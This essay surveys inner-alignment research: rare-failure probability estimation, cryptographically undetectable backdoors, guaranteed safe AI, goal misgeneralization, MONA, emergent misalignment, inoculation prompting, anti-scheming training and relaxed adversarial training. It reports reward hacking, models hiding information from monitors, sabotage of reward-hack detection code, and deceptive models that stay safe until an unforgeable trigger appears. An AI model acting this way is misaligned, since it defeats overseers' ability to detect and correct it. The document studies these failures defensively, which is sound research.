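Much of the established work on network verification proves only that small changes to a given input don't alter the output. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's regular competition as a comparison of tools for speed and for the size of problem they can handle. A proof about small changes covers only inputs close to the chosen ones, so it can't rule out a malign response to an input far from all of them.

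### Best guesses instead of proofs

ARC, which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, hopes to avoid the noise problem by giving up worst-case proof. Its researchers would presume that the leftovers don't add up, and revise the estimate if someone finds a reason that they do. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) describe this in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* as a familiar way of reasoning in mathematics that nobody has made precise.

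The paper's main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. Near 10,000, about one number in 9.2 is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true for about one number in 85, so there should be about 1.2 pairs between 10,000 and 10,100. The next step is to look for connections between the two events. A large prime is odd, so the number two above it is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other connections lower the estimate, but together the main known corrections raise it by about 30%, to 1.6. There are actually four pairs, which is more than expected but not astonishing.

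The same reasoning gives an estimate of 1.2 pairs of primes that differ by one. The right number is zero, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues stress that the method's probabilities account for chance but not for oversights like this. Before someone noticed the oversight, the method would have assigned a probability of 1 to the false claim that there are infinitely many such pairs.

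They want a program, which they call a heuristic estimator, that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. It should accept proofs, ignore irrelevant arguments, and give the same answer in whatever order the arguments arrive. They list six such properties and know of no estimator that has all of them. They also don't expect every valid argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, so a developer couldn't assume that an estimate was reliable just because many good arguments supported it.

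The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how the method might help with safety. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸. Estimating the three rates separately takes about three million test runs, whereas estimating the combined rate by testing would take about 10¹⁸.

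If the three conditions always occurred together, however, the chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. An inner optimiser could create such a connection, because a model that searched for ways to reach a harmful goal would bring about all the conditions the goal required. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on the account of the network behind it. To claim a limit on the risk, a developer would also need grounds for thinking that the account had not missed any such connection.

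### Behaviours too rare to sample

Running a network on random inputs and counting failures can measure how often it misbehaves, but rare failures take many runs to detect. If a behaviour occurs once per billion inputs, a million runs have only a 0.1% chance of revealing it. It takes about three billion runs for a 95% chance, and about 100 billion to measure the rate to within roughly 10%. After a million runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about three in a million. At that rate, a service that answers a billion requests a day could still fail 3,000 times daily.

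Rare failures can also become common. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes a deceptively aligned model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Convincing evidence of that date might be extremely rare in the test inputs but present in nearly every input once 2032 arrives.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways of estimating how often language models with one, two and four layers produce a rare output. The output was a particular token being the model's top choice for the next token. They generated inputs in eight simple ways, such as by stringing together random Spanish words or taking fragments of Python code. For each model and type of input, they measured the rates by running the model about 4.3 billion times, then picked 256 tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a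 billion. They limited each estimation method to the computation needed for 65,536 runs. The measured rates are rough at the bottom of the range, where a token appears only about four times.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which makes the relevant inputs more common and then corrects for the change. For example, if a word that triggers the behaviour appears in one input in a thousand, the method might put it in half of the inputs and count each failure as 1/500 of a failure. Two other methods extrapolate from the model's internal activity. The better one splits the activity just before the output into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then pair every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion combinations, most of which never occurred in a run.

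Both importance-sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods. The simpler extrapolation method was barely better than guessing the same rate for every token. The result was disappointing for ARC because importance sampling works by finding inputs that cause the failure, so training a model to lower its estimates amounts to ordinary adversarial training.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because a search for inputs can fail where an estimate succeeds. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled version of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen 256-bit hash, but it is easy to estimate that a random input does so with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. A search would similarly fail to expose a deceptive model that misbehaved only when shown the factors of a huge number.

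To catch deceptive alignment, they suggest estimating the chance of catastrophic behaviour over a distribution of inputs broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything the model might meet in use. They add that the definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that a model couldn't meet it by accident. Suppose realistic signs of deployment appear in one in 10¹⁵ of these inputs, and a deceptive model misbehaves whenever it sees them. If a harmless model produced the same output by accident once in 10¹² inputs, the deception would change the estimate by only 0.1%.

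The experiments also differ greatly from this use. The tokens in each input are independent of one another, unlike those in real text. The behaviour is a single token, which a developer could filter out, whereas harmful plans would take many steps.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a further problem with Wu and Hilton's methods, which often returned an estimate of zero that the scoring rule couldn't handle. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a developer wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu propose a scoring rule that accepts zeros and a new estimation method that divides one rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-billion event might become nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance.

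When the scoring treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat the better extrapolation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the extrapolation method could score better because its estimates tended to be too high. That tendency in small experiments isn't a proven upper limit, though a cautious developer might still prefer it. The new method is also limited because it relies on a fitted approximation to the model's internal activity.

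### Estimating without running the network

In 2025, ARC reorganised its research around the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output at least as well as random testing does, by analysing the network's structure. *Competing with sampling* explains how this could help. A developer would build a detector that labels outputs as catastrophic or not, search for inputs that make catastrophes likely, and train the model to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe. This requires good estimates of very small probabilities and a detector that a more capable model can't fool. The detector is a separate problem, which ARC thinks its wider agenda can address.

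ARC calls its central conjecture the matching sampling principle. Roughly, the conjecture is that every network has an explanation, at most a constant factor longer than the network's description, that a program can use to estimate the network's average output as accurately as random testing could in the same time. The explanation doesn't have to make sense to people. In a more useful version of the conjecture, a second program builds the explanation while the network trains, and takes at most a constant factor longer than training. If the two took equally long, the total computing time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

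The clearest result so far concerns networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Their method starts with a description of the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes it, without running any inputs through the network. It tracks the averages, how the units vary together and, in the more detailed versions, finer features of the distribution's shape.

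For sufficiently wide networks of a fixed depth, the estimation method provably takes less computation than testing for the same accuracy, by a factor that grows with the network's width. The proof covers only a restricted class of networks and small target errors. In experiments on networks 256 units wide, the best versions of the method beat testing by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than testing.

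The results for rare events are the most relevant to safety. On networks with four hidden layers, the method used about as much computation as 5,695 test runs. That many runs would usually miss any event rarer than one in several thousand. The method's typical error stayed below 30% for events with a probability of about two in a million, and it still beat the alternatives at probabilities down to about two in a hundred million.

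A random network has learned nothing, so it has no goals to find. The proofs also concern the average error over random draws of the weights, but training selects weights that are far from random. Wu and colleagues say their method wouldn't work well for the whole of training. They tested it by training a small network to copy a random one. This succeeded but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

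For trained networks, the researchers propose separating the structure that training has put into the weights from the remaining randomness, and expect this to require a record of the training process. Nobody has yet shown how to do this for a large model. The Alignment Research Center has since opened a public contest to improve the algorithms, again for random networks. In *Returning to ARC*, the group's executive director calls the agenda an ambitious bet, which seems right. If it succeeded, a developer could state an estimated probability of catastrophe for a particular model, but no current result supports such a statement about a model in use.

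### Flaws that nobody could detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant some hidden behaviours that no practical inspection would detect. This rules out a practical method that finds every flaw in every network. The result matters most to someone who receives a network from a stranger.

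The result implies much less about flaws that arise by themselves. The proof relies on a person who deliberately uses cryptography to hide a flaw. It gives no reason to think that gradient descent would produce such a structure by chance, and a flaw that nobody tried to hide might be easy to find. A developer who controls the whole training process can also record it, including its random choices, and so has more information than an outsider. ARC's plan to build an explanation during training depends on this advantage.

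Deceptive alignment falls between these two cases. Nobody plants the behaviour, but a capable model might choose a signal that its developers couldn't produce, and so hide its intentions almost as well as a human attacker would. The theorem means that developers can't infer safety merely because a thorough search found nothing, though it doesn't make such concealment likely.

### Limits on what a system can do

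If inspection might miss a malign model, a developer could try to guarantee that the model can't do harm anyway. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with this aim. Each has three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines what must not happen, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability that the system violates the specification. The Bayesian harm checker in the previous section is similar, with a set of weighted hypotheses as its world model.

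Suppose an AI controls the gates of a reservoir, and the specification is that water must never flow over the dam. According to the world model, the water rises by at most half a metre an hour while the gates are shut, and the gates take at most half an hour to open and stop the rise. If the water is two metres below the top and the AI proposes to keep the gates shut for three hours, the verifier can approve, because the water would rise by at most 1.5 metres in that time and another 0.25 metres while the gates opened. The verifier would reject a proposal to keep them shut for four hours, because the water could then rise by 2.25 metres.

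The main attraction of this approach is that the guarantee doesn't depend on why the AI made the proposal. It would hold even if the controller were an inner optimiser that wanted to flood the valley, as long as the world model was right and the AI could act only through the gates. But the guarantee doesn't show that the controller has no harmful goal, so it gives no reason to trust the same network anywhere else. If the AI also writes reports for the dam's engineers, it might persuade them to switch the verifier off, and the calculation about water levels wouldn't reveal this.

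Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification. This condition is demanding, and much of the criticism that applies to the approach concerns it. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned world models, Yu (2026) concludes that accurate predictions don't establish safety, because errors in other parts of the system, such as its observations or memory, can still lead to unsafe decisions. A world model with a low average error could also be unsafe if it predicted the reservoir correctly on nearly every day of the year but failed during a dangerous storm.

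Großmann adds that the relevant facts may be unknown or may not exist yet. He imagines an AI that helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind. The work is harmless until a new pathogen appears that uses a closely related binding process, and then the same help could be dangerous. No world model built before then would have included the pathogen.

The definition of guaranteed safe AI partly answers these objections. A world model only needs enough detail for the specification and the setting, and it should err on the side of caution where details are uncertain. The reservoir model sets an upper limit on how fast the water can rise without predicting the weather, and engineers might justify that limit from the size of the rivers. A developer can also use several world models and require the guarantee to hold under each. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt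 Reliably* (2026) proposes that an AI agent should learn a world model in a form that a verifier can analyse, and correct it with experience. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error from simplifying the world. The paper's approach is a proposal rather than a working system for open-ended tasks.

As with the Bayesian checker, too much caution would block nearly every action. That may be tolerable for a system that controls a dam, but an assistant that advises millions of people would need a world model that covers how they react. Nobody knows a useful upper limit on the harm that advice can do.

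The specification is another difficulty. Großmann argues that people's values conflict and change over time, and that AI systems may themselves change them, so there is no fixed target to verify the systems against. Some philosophers reply that a fair procedure could choose the principles that AI should follow. He answers that somebody would then have to define a fair procedure. This is a strong objection to verifying that an AI serves human values in general, but it has less force against a specification that water must not flow over a dam.

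The hardness results he cites also matter less here, because a verifier that examines one proposed action at a time doesn't have to analyse the network. An untrusted AI could even write the proof that an action is safe, because a simple program can check each step of a formal proof.

No such program can check whether the world model matches reality, because that has to be judged from evidence. In 2024, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funding body, launched a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop this kind of system, including tools that help people and AI write world models together. AI assistance may be necessary, since a model of a power grid or an economy would be too large for people to write unaided. But a trained network that helps write the world model might itself be malign, as might the network in a Scientist AI. If it left out an effect it meant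 to exploit, the proof that an action was safe would be valid, but the action would still be harmful. People would have to notice the omission themselves, which they could hardly do unless the world model were written in a form they could read.

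## Changing training to make a harmful objective less likely

During training, developers can try to influence a system's objective through the tasks they set, the size of the network, the computation it may use and the behaviour they reward. Checks on the system's actions don't change its objective. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), Demski objected that nobody had shown a link between training and the inner objective. Most of the relevant experiments came later, so it is worth checking how well the objection has held up.

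### Removing the reasons to search

Hubinger and colleagues list several features of a task and a training method that might favour inner optimisers. They didn't test these hypotheses.

A more varied task makes training more likely to produce a model that searches. Developers could therefore build many narrow systems that each provide one service, instead of a single general one. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues thought this approach might remain competitive, but that looks less likely now that the leading products are general-purpose models.

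Training only on narrow tasks might not be enough to prevent inner optimisers. If training strongly favours short programs, a network trained on a single long maze could still learn a general method for finding paths, because the method takes less space than a list of every turn. Avoiding every task from which a model could learn human planning would also mean excluding most human writing from the training data, which would rule out language models as they exist today.

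The model's size is also relevant. A table that learns the answer to each input separately can never be an inner optimiser, while a large, flexible network has the capacity to run a search. Shrinking the network could therefore make inner optimisers rarer, but those that still arise could be worse aligned, because a small network may be unable to represent the intended objective accurately.

A limit on running time should favour models that learn useful habits during training and so need to search less when they run. Memory has the opposite effect, because a model that can save intermediate results can spread a long calculation over many steps. Despite this concern, developers have since built models that often write out long chains of working before they answer, which makes them perform much better.

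Limiting time may make inner optimisers less likely, but it may also make those that do arise more likely to have the wrong objective. Working out which actions serve a distant goal takes computation, and a model can save that computation by caring directly about things that usually accompany the goal. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to deduce that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of having children twenty years later, which takes much longer than disliking pain.

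Developers could also write the search by hand, as they do in the best chess and Go programs, and train a network only to rate the outcomes. The network would then gain less from learning a search of its own, and developers could train its ratings directly to predict the reward. Its ratings could still be wrong in situations unlike those in training. It is also unclear what hand-written search would suit open-ended work such as programming or research.

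Nearly all these changes remove something that makes AI systems useful. In most later work, researchers therefore accept that a model may search, and they try to influence which objective it pursues.

### The coin at the end of the level

As with the red doors, several objectives can earn the same reward in training, and this can happen even when the data are enough to identify the right one. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a room where pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. If the reward depends on the lamp, a model whose objective is light and one whose objective is pressing the button will behave identically. The timing of the reward shows that it comes from the lamp, but training can still produce either model.

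*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that created this kind of ambiguity in a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to use them for the wrong goal.

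The success rate alone can hide this. In a similar experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an ordinary agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Most of the ordinary agent's successes could therefore be accidents, because the coin often lies on the way to the end. The difference of 3.6 percentage points might only mean that the ordinary agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

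When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents ignored it much less often, and randomising more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment in which the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of a training level. The resulting agent also found coins in the rest of the level, where it had never seen one during training.

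But the amount of variation needed differs between tasks. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agents learned to go to that corner. Placing the cheese at random within a small region around the corner helped somewhat, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always worked in training.

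In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. When tested with a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the reward favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the inductive bias of the network and its training method. A developer who needed the agent to go by shape would have had to discover the preference for colour by testing.

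The goal can also change at more than one point between the reward and the agent's decisions. These agents have one part that chooses actions and another, the critic, that estimates future reward and guides the training of the first. In CoinRun, the reward was for reaching the coin, but the critic gave high values to the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall passable. The critic rated the position just before the wall most highly, but the agent kept running right, through the wall, in all 114 trials where it got that far.

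Langosco and colleagues stress that their work doesn't demonstrate inner optimisers. An agent with a simple habit of running right would behave the same way as one that planned how to get to the right. Their remedy also depends on knowing which two things coincide in training. A developer can easily move a coin, but can't vary a feature nobody has noticed or produce a convincing example of a situation that doesn't exist yet.

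### Limiting how far ahead reward reaches

In CoinRun, the agents learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct. Often the reward itself is faulty, and a model can earn it in ways its developers would reject if they understood them. This is called reward hacking, and it is especially hard to catch when a step that looks harmless sets up an undeserved reward later.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make a harmful objective less likely in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by strengthening whatever earned it reward. Ordinarily, an action gets credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, credits each action with only its immediate reward and an approval score, which is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The model can still learn long plans,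 but only through the overseer's approval.

One of the experiments asked a language model to write tests for a programming task and then write code that passed them. The first step earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, but not for how thoroughly they covered the task. A model could therefore make the second step easy by writing trivial tests. With invented numbers, the credit for the first step might look like this:

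| Tests written | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the code | Credit in ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests. MONA doesn't favour the thorough ones, but it removes the reason to prefer the others.

Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, ten times each with ordinary training and with MONA, using the same rewards. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but simple tests, and its code scored well on them but badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but did better on the good tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, and they suspect this affected what it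 learned.

In a second experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced a model that avoided the penalty but scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more or less favourably depending on the applicant's nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance didn't change, and it scored about as well as possible without information about nationality.

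In the third experiment, an agent in a simple grid earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. The game was supposed to end after one box, but the agent could block the camera monitoring the hole and then push in a second. If one box takes 10 steps and the trick takes 30, the intended plan earns 0.9 points and the trick earns 1.7. Agents that optimised over a long enough horizon learned the trick, but the MONA agent didn't. When the researchers made the approval score less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well at some horizons without using the trick.

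The overseer must approve actions based on whether they look sensible in advance, because rewarding their results can bring back the problem. The researchers replaced the overseer in the loan task with a frozen copy of a model, which read each summary and made a decision, and used the quality of that decision as the approval score. The model being trained soon learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary again, because the frozen copy responded to that tone.

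MONA can't prevent reward hacks that take only one step. For example, the programming model could write code that recognises the expected tests and returns a stored answer to each. MONA also stops a model from learning effective strategies whose early steps look pointless to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a Go program, that experts first took for a mistake. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough. They see it as a method to understand before developers need it.

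*MONA* includes a theorem showing that, at each step, ordinary training gives the agent an incentive to control all later states and rewards, whereas MONA gives it an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. With MONA, the agent could still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action, but not by setting up a later reward.

If a model's inner objective reached no further ahead than its training reward, MONA would also prevent deceptive alignment, which requires a longer-term objective. But the theorem is about what training rewards, and the inner objective might be different. Richard Ngo similarly questioned short-sighted training in 2020, because a model might learn to optimise over longer periods anyway. Farquhar and colleagues themselves point out that language models learn to write coherent paragraphs from training that scores one token at a time.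 They claim only to remove an incentive, and accept that a model might pursue reward hacks for other reasons. MONA gives developers good control over the base objective's horizon, but its experiments didn't measure the horizon of an inner objective.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Reward hacking might matter more if a model also learns other behaviour from it. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a language model to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect they named emergent misalignment. This suggests that models can generalise from a narrow set of examples to broader behaviour.

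Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested a simple way to keep a model from learning a bad behaviour from its training examples. They added an instruction asking for the behaviour during training, then removed it when they tested the model. In a harmless demonstration, they trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" during training, it later answered in English but still often used capitals.

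The instruction probably works by making the examples less surprising. Suppose a model writes insecure code 5% of the time unprompted and 90% of the time when asked, and that all the training examples are insecure. Without the instruction, training has to raise the rate by 95 percentage points, and a general change in the model's character is one way to do so. With the instruction, training has to raise it by only 10 points, which puts much less pressure on the model to change how it behaves when nobody has asked for insecure code.

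The same method worked on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on three datasets that cause it, one of insecure code, one of reward hacks and one of unpopular tastes in art and music. Adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated misaligned answers for all three. The models still learned the narrow behaviours, such as writing insecure code. The method also worked on a smaller version of GPT-4.1 and on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model.

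Control experiments support the explanation. An instruction that mentioned code but no flaws gave no protection, and neither did a meaningless string. The researchers also created a backdoor, a hidden signal that triggers bad behaviour, by combining 6,000 insecure examples that contained the signal with 6,000 secure ones that didn't. The backdoor became much weaker when an instruction described the model as evil only in the presence of "an unusual token", even though the instruction didn't name the token. Just calling the model evil was much less effective.

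The treated models still gave misaligned answers very occasionally, and certain instructions easily brought the behaviour back. Even an instruction that only told the model what kind of code it wrote could do this. The model may have learned to keep the behaviour for particular contexts instead of losing it, which would be a poor result if an attacker or the model itself could bring about such a context.

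Developers can estimate beforehand which instruction will work. A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, found that instructions which brought out the bad behaviour more strongly before training tended to suppress it better afterwards. Measuring this only requires running the model before training. However, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that in tests on emergent misalignment, the instructions often failed to bring out the unwanted behaviour, possibly because safety training had made the models refuse harmful requests. The researchers tried ten rewordings and got the best results by asking for "a villainous and wicked advisor".

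Tan and colleagues trained models only to copy examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method to reinforcement learning on real programming tasks. They told a model about ways to cheat on such tasks, then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacks, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

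Ordinary safety training only partly corrected the misalignment. The model behaved well in tests that resembled the conversations used in that training, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable worked much better. It still cheated on nearly every task, but the broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90%. Preventing the cheating also worked, as did making the safety training more varied.

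This result is valuable because it comes from the kind of training that developers use. However, a cut of 75 to 90% still leaves some misalignment. The researchers also helped the model discover the cheats, so the study doesn't show how often the problem would arise without that help.

### Training models not to scheme

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, tried to train models directly against covert actions. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) defines these as actions a model hides from the people it works for, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. The researchers wrote principles that forbid such actions, then trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about the principles before acting.

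The researchers compared the models before and after this training on 26 evaluations that differed greatly from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. In another experiment, they trained a model to pursue a hidden goal. The anti-scheming training then largely stopped this behaviour, but the researchers could still provoke misbehaviour when they tried harder.

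A thirtyfold reduction on unfamiliar tasks is strong evidence that the training changed the models' behaviour. o3 still took a covert action in 0.4% of attempts, or about one in 250. The evaluations are designed to tempt models, so this rate isn't an estimate of how often o3 would misbehave in ordinary use.

The result is harder to interpret because the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Schoen and colleagues found causal evidence that covert actions became less common when models were aware of being tested and more common when they weren't. They therefore couldn't rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement.

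Suppose the training only taught o3 to recognise 97% of tests, and that o3 always behaved well when it recognised one. If it took covert actions in 13% of the remaining tests, its overall rate would be about 0.4%. This matches the measured rate, but in real use the model might be as bad as before. Nothing suggests that this extreme case is true, and researchers can check to some extent by reading the models' visible reasoning, but the overall rate alone can't rule it out.

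*AI Deception* (2025), a survey, argues that attempts to suppress deceptive behaviour also select for more covert forms. The loan experiment seems to be an example, because the model avoided the monitor while still using the applicant's nationality. But when Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, the model still hid the information. They think it was already inclined not to mention nationality before training. The penalty may therefore have contributed little to the concealment, so the experiment is weak evidence for the survey's argument.

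### How strong the link is

The experiments make Demski's story of completely unrelated objectives less plausible, at least for models like those tested. Moving a few coins, adding one sentence to the training examples or rewarding a model for following written principles changed behaviour in the intended direction, often by a large factor and in situations outside the training data. So many successes would be unlikely if training had no connection with what models pursue.

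His narrower claim, that nobody has strong grounds for specific predictions about inner objectives, has held up better. Inoculation prompting comes closest to refuting it, because a measurement made before training helps to predict the result. Even there, small differences between instructions have unexpected effects. Instructions that mentioned malice prevented emergent misalignment almost completely, while those that only mentioned evil worked less well. Tan and colleagues also taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well than an instruction to use capitals.

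Some of the effects would have been very hard to foresee. Training GPT-4.1 on the dataset of unpopular tastes, which included a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, made it more likely to give misaligned answers. Training on a matching dataset of popular tastes didn't have this effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model somehow perceived malicious intent in the odd answers. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. Someone who wanted to give a model a mild dislike of risk, as in the proposal that Demski criticised, would need to know what else the same training might teach.

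The evidence is also narrow. The CoinRun agents were small networks that learned one game. The strongest results on language models come from a handful of systems, and the MONA experiments with language models used tasks of only two steps. Newer models work on much longer tasks and may be better at recognising tests. To show that the link holds for them, researchers would have to predict the effect of a change in training before making it, then check the prediction in situations the model couldn't distinguish from real use.

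Even a long run of correct predictions would be evidence only about behaviour. That is enough if a model's objective shows in what it does, as it did when the coin moved, but not for deceptive alignment, which Schoen and colleagues say their study doesn't address. A deceptive model would respond to each of these methods by behaving better wherever it expected its developers to look, and its objective could stay the same. A developer who used these methods could report how far a particular kind of misbehaviour fell in particular tests, but would need other evidence to say that the model had no harmful objective.

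## Training against the inputs that cause failure

Developers can also use adversarial training to search for bad behaviour on inputs that ordinary training would never reach. Like the robust approach, it aims to make a model behave acceptably on every input. But it corrects only the failures that the search finds.

### How the loop works

1. Train a model until it does its task well.
2. Have an adversary, which may be a person, a program or another model, search for an input that makes the model behave unacceptably.
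3. Have an overseer confirm that the behaviour is unacceptable.
4. Train the model to behave acceptably on that input.
5. Search again, and stop when a search of some agreed length finds nothing.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) uses "unacceptable" in a much narrower sense than "wrong". An honest mistake counts as acceptable, and so does doing nothing interesting. Acceptable behaviour might mean never deceiving anyone, for example. Following Christiano, Hubinger wants a definition strict enough that developers could be happy with any model that always met it and scored well on average, but lenient enough that meeting it doesn't make a hard task much harder.

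The weak point of this approach is the search for failures. Christiano illustrated this by supposing that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A day of searching would then turn up 16 failures, a year 24, and a thousand years only 34. The world is far more complicated than any training process, so a system in wide use will meet situations that the adversary never tried.

A deceptive model makes this much worse if it waits for a sign that nobody can produce during training, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a number from a public code-breaking challenge. If the adversary offers false factors, the model can multiply them to check, and then keep behaving well. The adversary never finds the failing input, so there is nothing to correct in the fourth step of the loop. Hubinger points out that any sign will do if it is easier to check than to produce, even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis,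 an open problem in mathematics. RSA-2048 certainly has factors, but the adversary can't show that such a proof exists.

### Describing inputs instead of producing them

Christiano proposed making the adversary's job easier by letting it describe a class of inputs, such as "any input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", instead of producing a specific input. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input, and training against pseudo-inputs is called relaxed adversarial training.

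Some descriptions ask too much of the model. Nobody can expect it to behave well on "inputs that would make it want to kill everyone", because the description assumes the failure. Christiano wanted to exclude descriptions like this. Hubinger instead weights each description by how likely it is to apply when people use the system. For a class of inputs α, the model's penalty is

P(an input in use belongs to α) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given that it does).

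Suppose one input in a million contains the factors, and the model would do something catastrophic on 90% of those inputs. The penalty is then 0.9 in a million, and training can reduce it even though nobody knows the factors. This resembles estimating the probability of rare outputs, except that an overseer judges the probabilities after examining the model.

The adversary looks for the class of inputs with the largest penalty. That penalty can't exceed the model's total risk, but it can be much smaller. Suppose a model would behave unacceptably in response to any of a thousand unrelated signs, each with a penalty of one in a million. Its total risk is about one in a thousand, but an adversary that described the signs one at a time would report a risk a thousand times too low. The adversary could avoid this error by describing all the signs together, or by naming the class "inputs on which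 this model behaves unacceptably". But that last description would not help the overseer work out the risk.

### What the overseer has to see

In Hubinger's scheme, the overseer is a person who can consult the model being examined. This should make the overseer at least as well informed as the model, but a malign model could give misleading help. Hubinger suggests relying on an earlier version that people already trust, and checking often enough that a new version can't learn to fool the earlier one between checks. If a check fails after 1,000 training steps, developers can find the step where the problem began with about ten more checks on saved versions, halving the range each time. They can then retrain from just before that step.

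The overseer must also meet four conditions.

- When it judges the risk to be below some limit, the risk really is below that limit.
- For any model whose risk is above the limit, there is some description that would convince the overseer of this.
- The adversary can find that description without too much difficulty.
- Training can find a good model that the overseer is able to recognise as good.

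Hubinger considers the last condition the most critical. The overseer starts out uncertain and approves a model only if it understands the model well enough to rule out unacceptable behaviour. An opaque model would therefore fail the check whether it was malign or harmless. If every model capable enough to be useful is too hard to understand, the overseer will approve none of them, and developers who want a product will be tempted to lower the standard.

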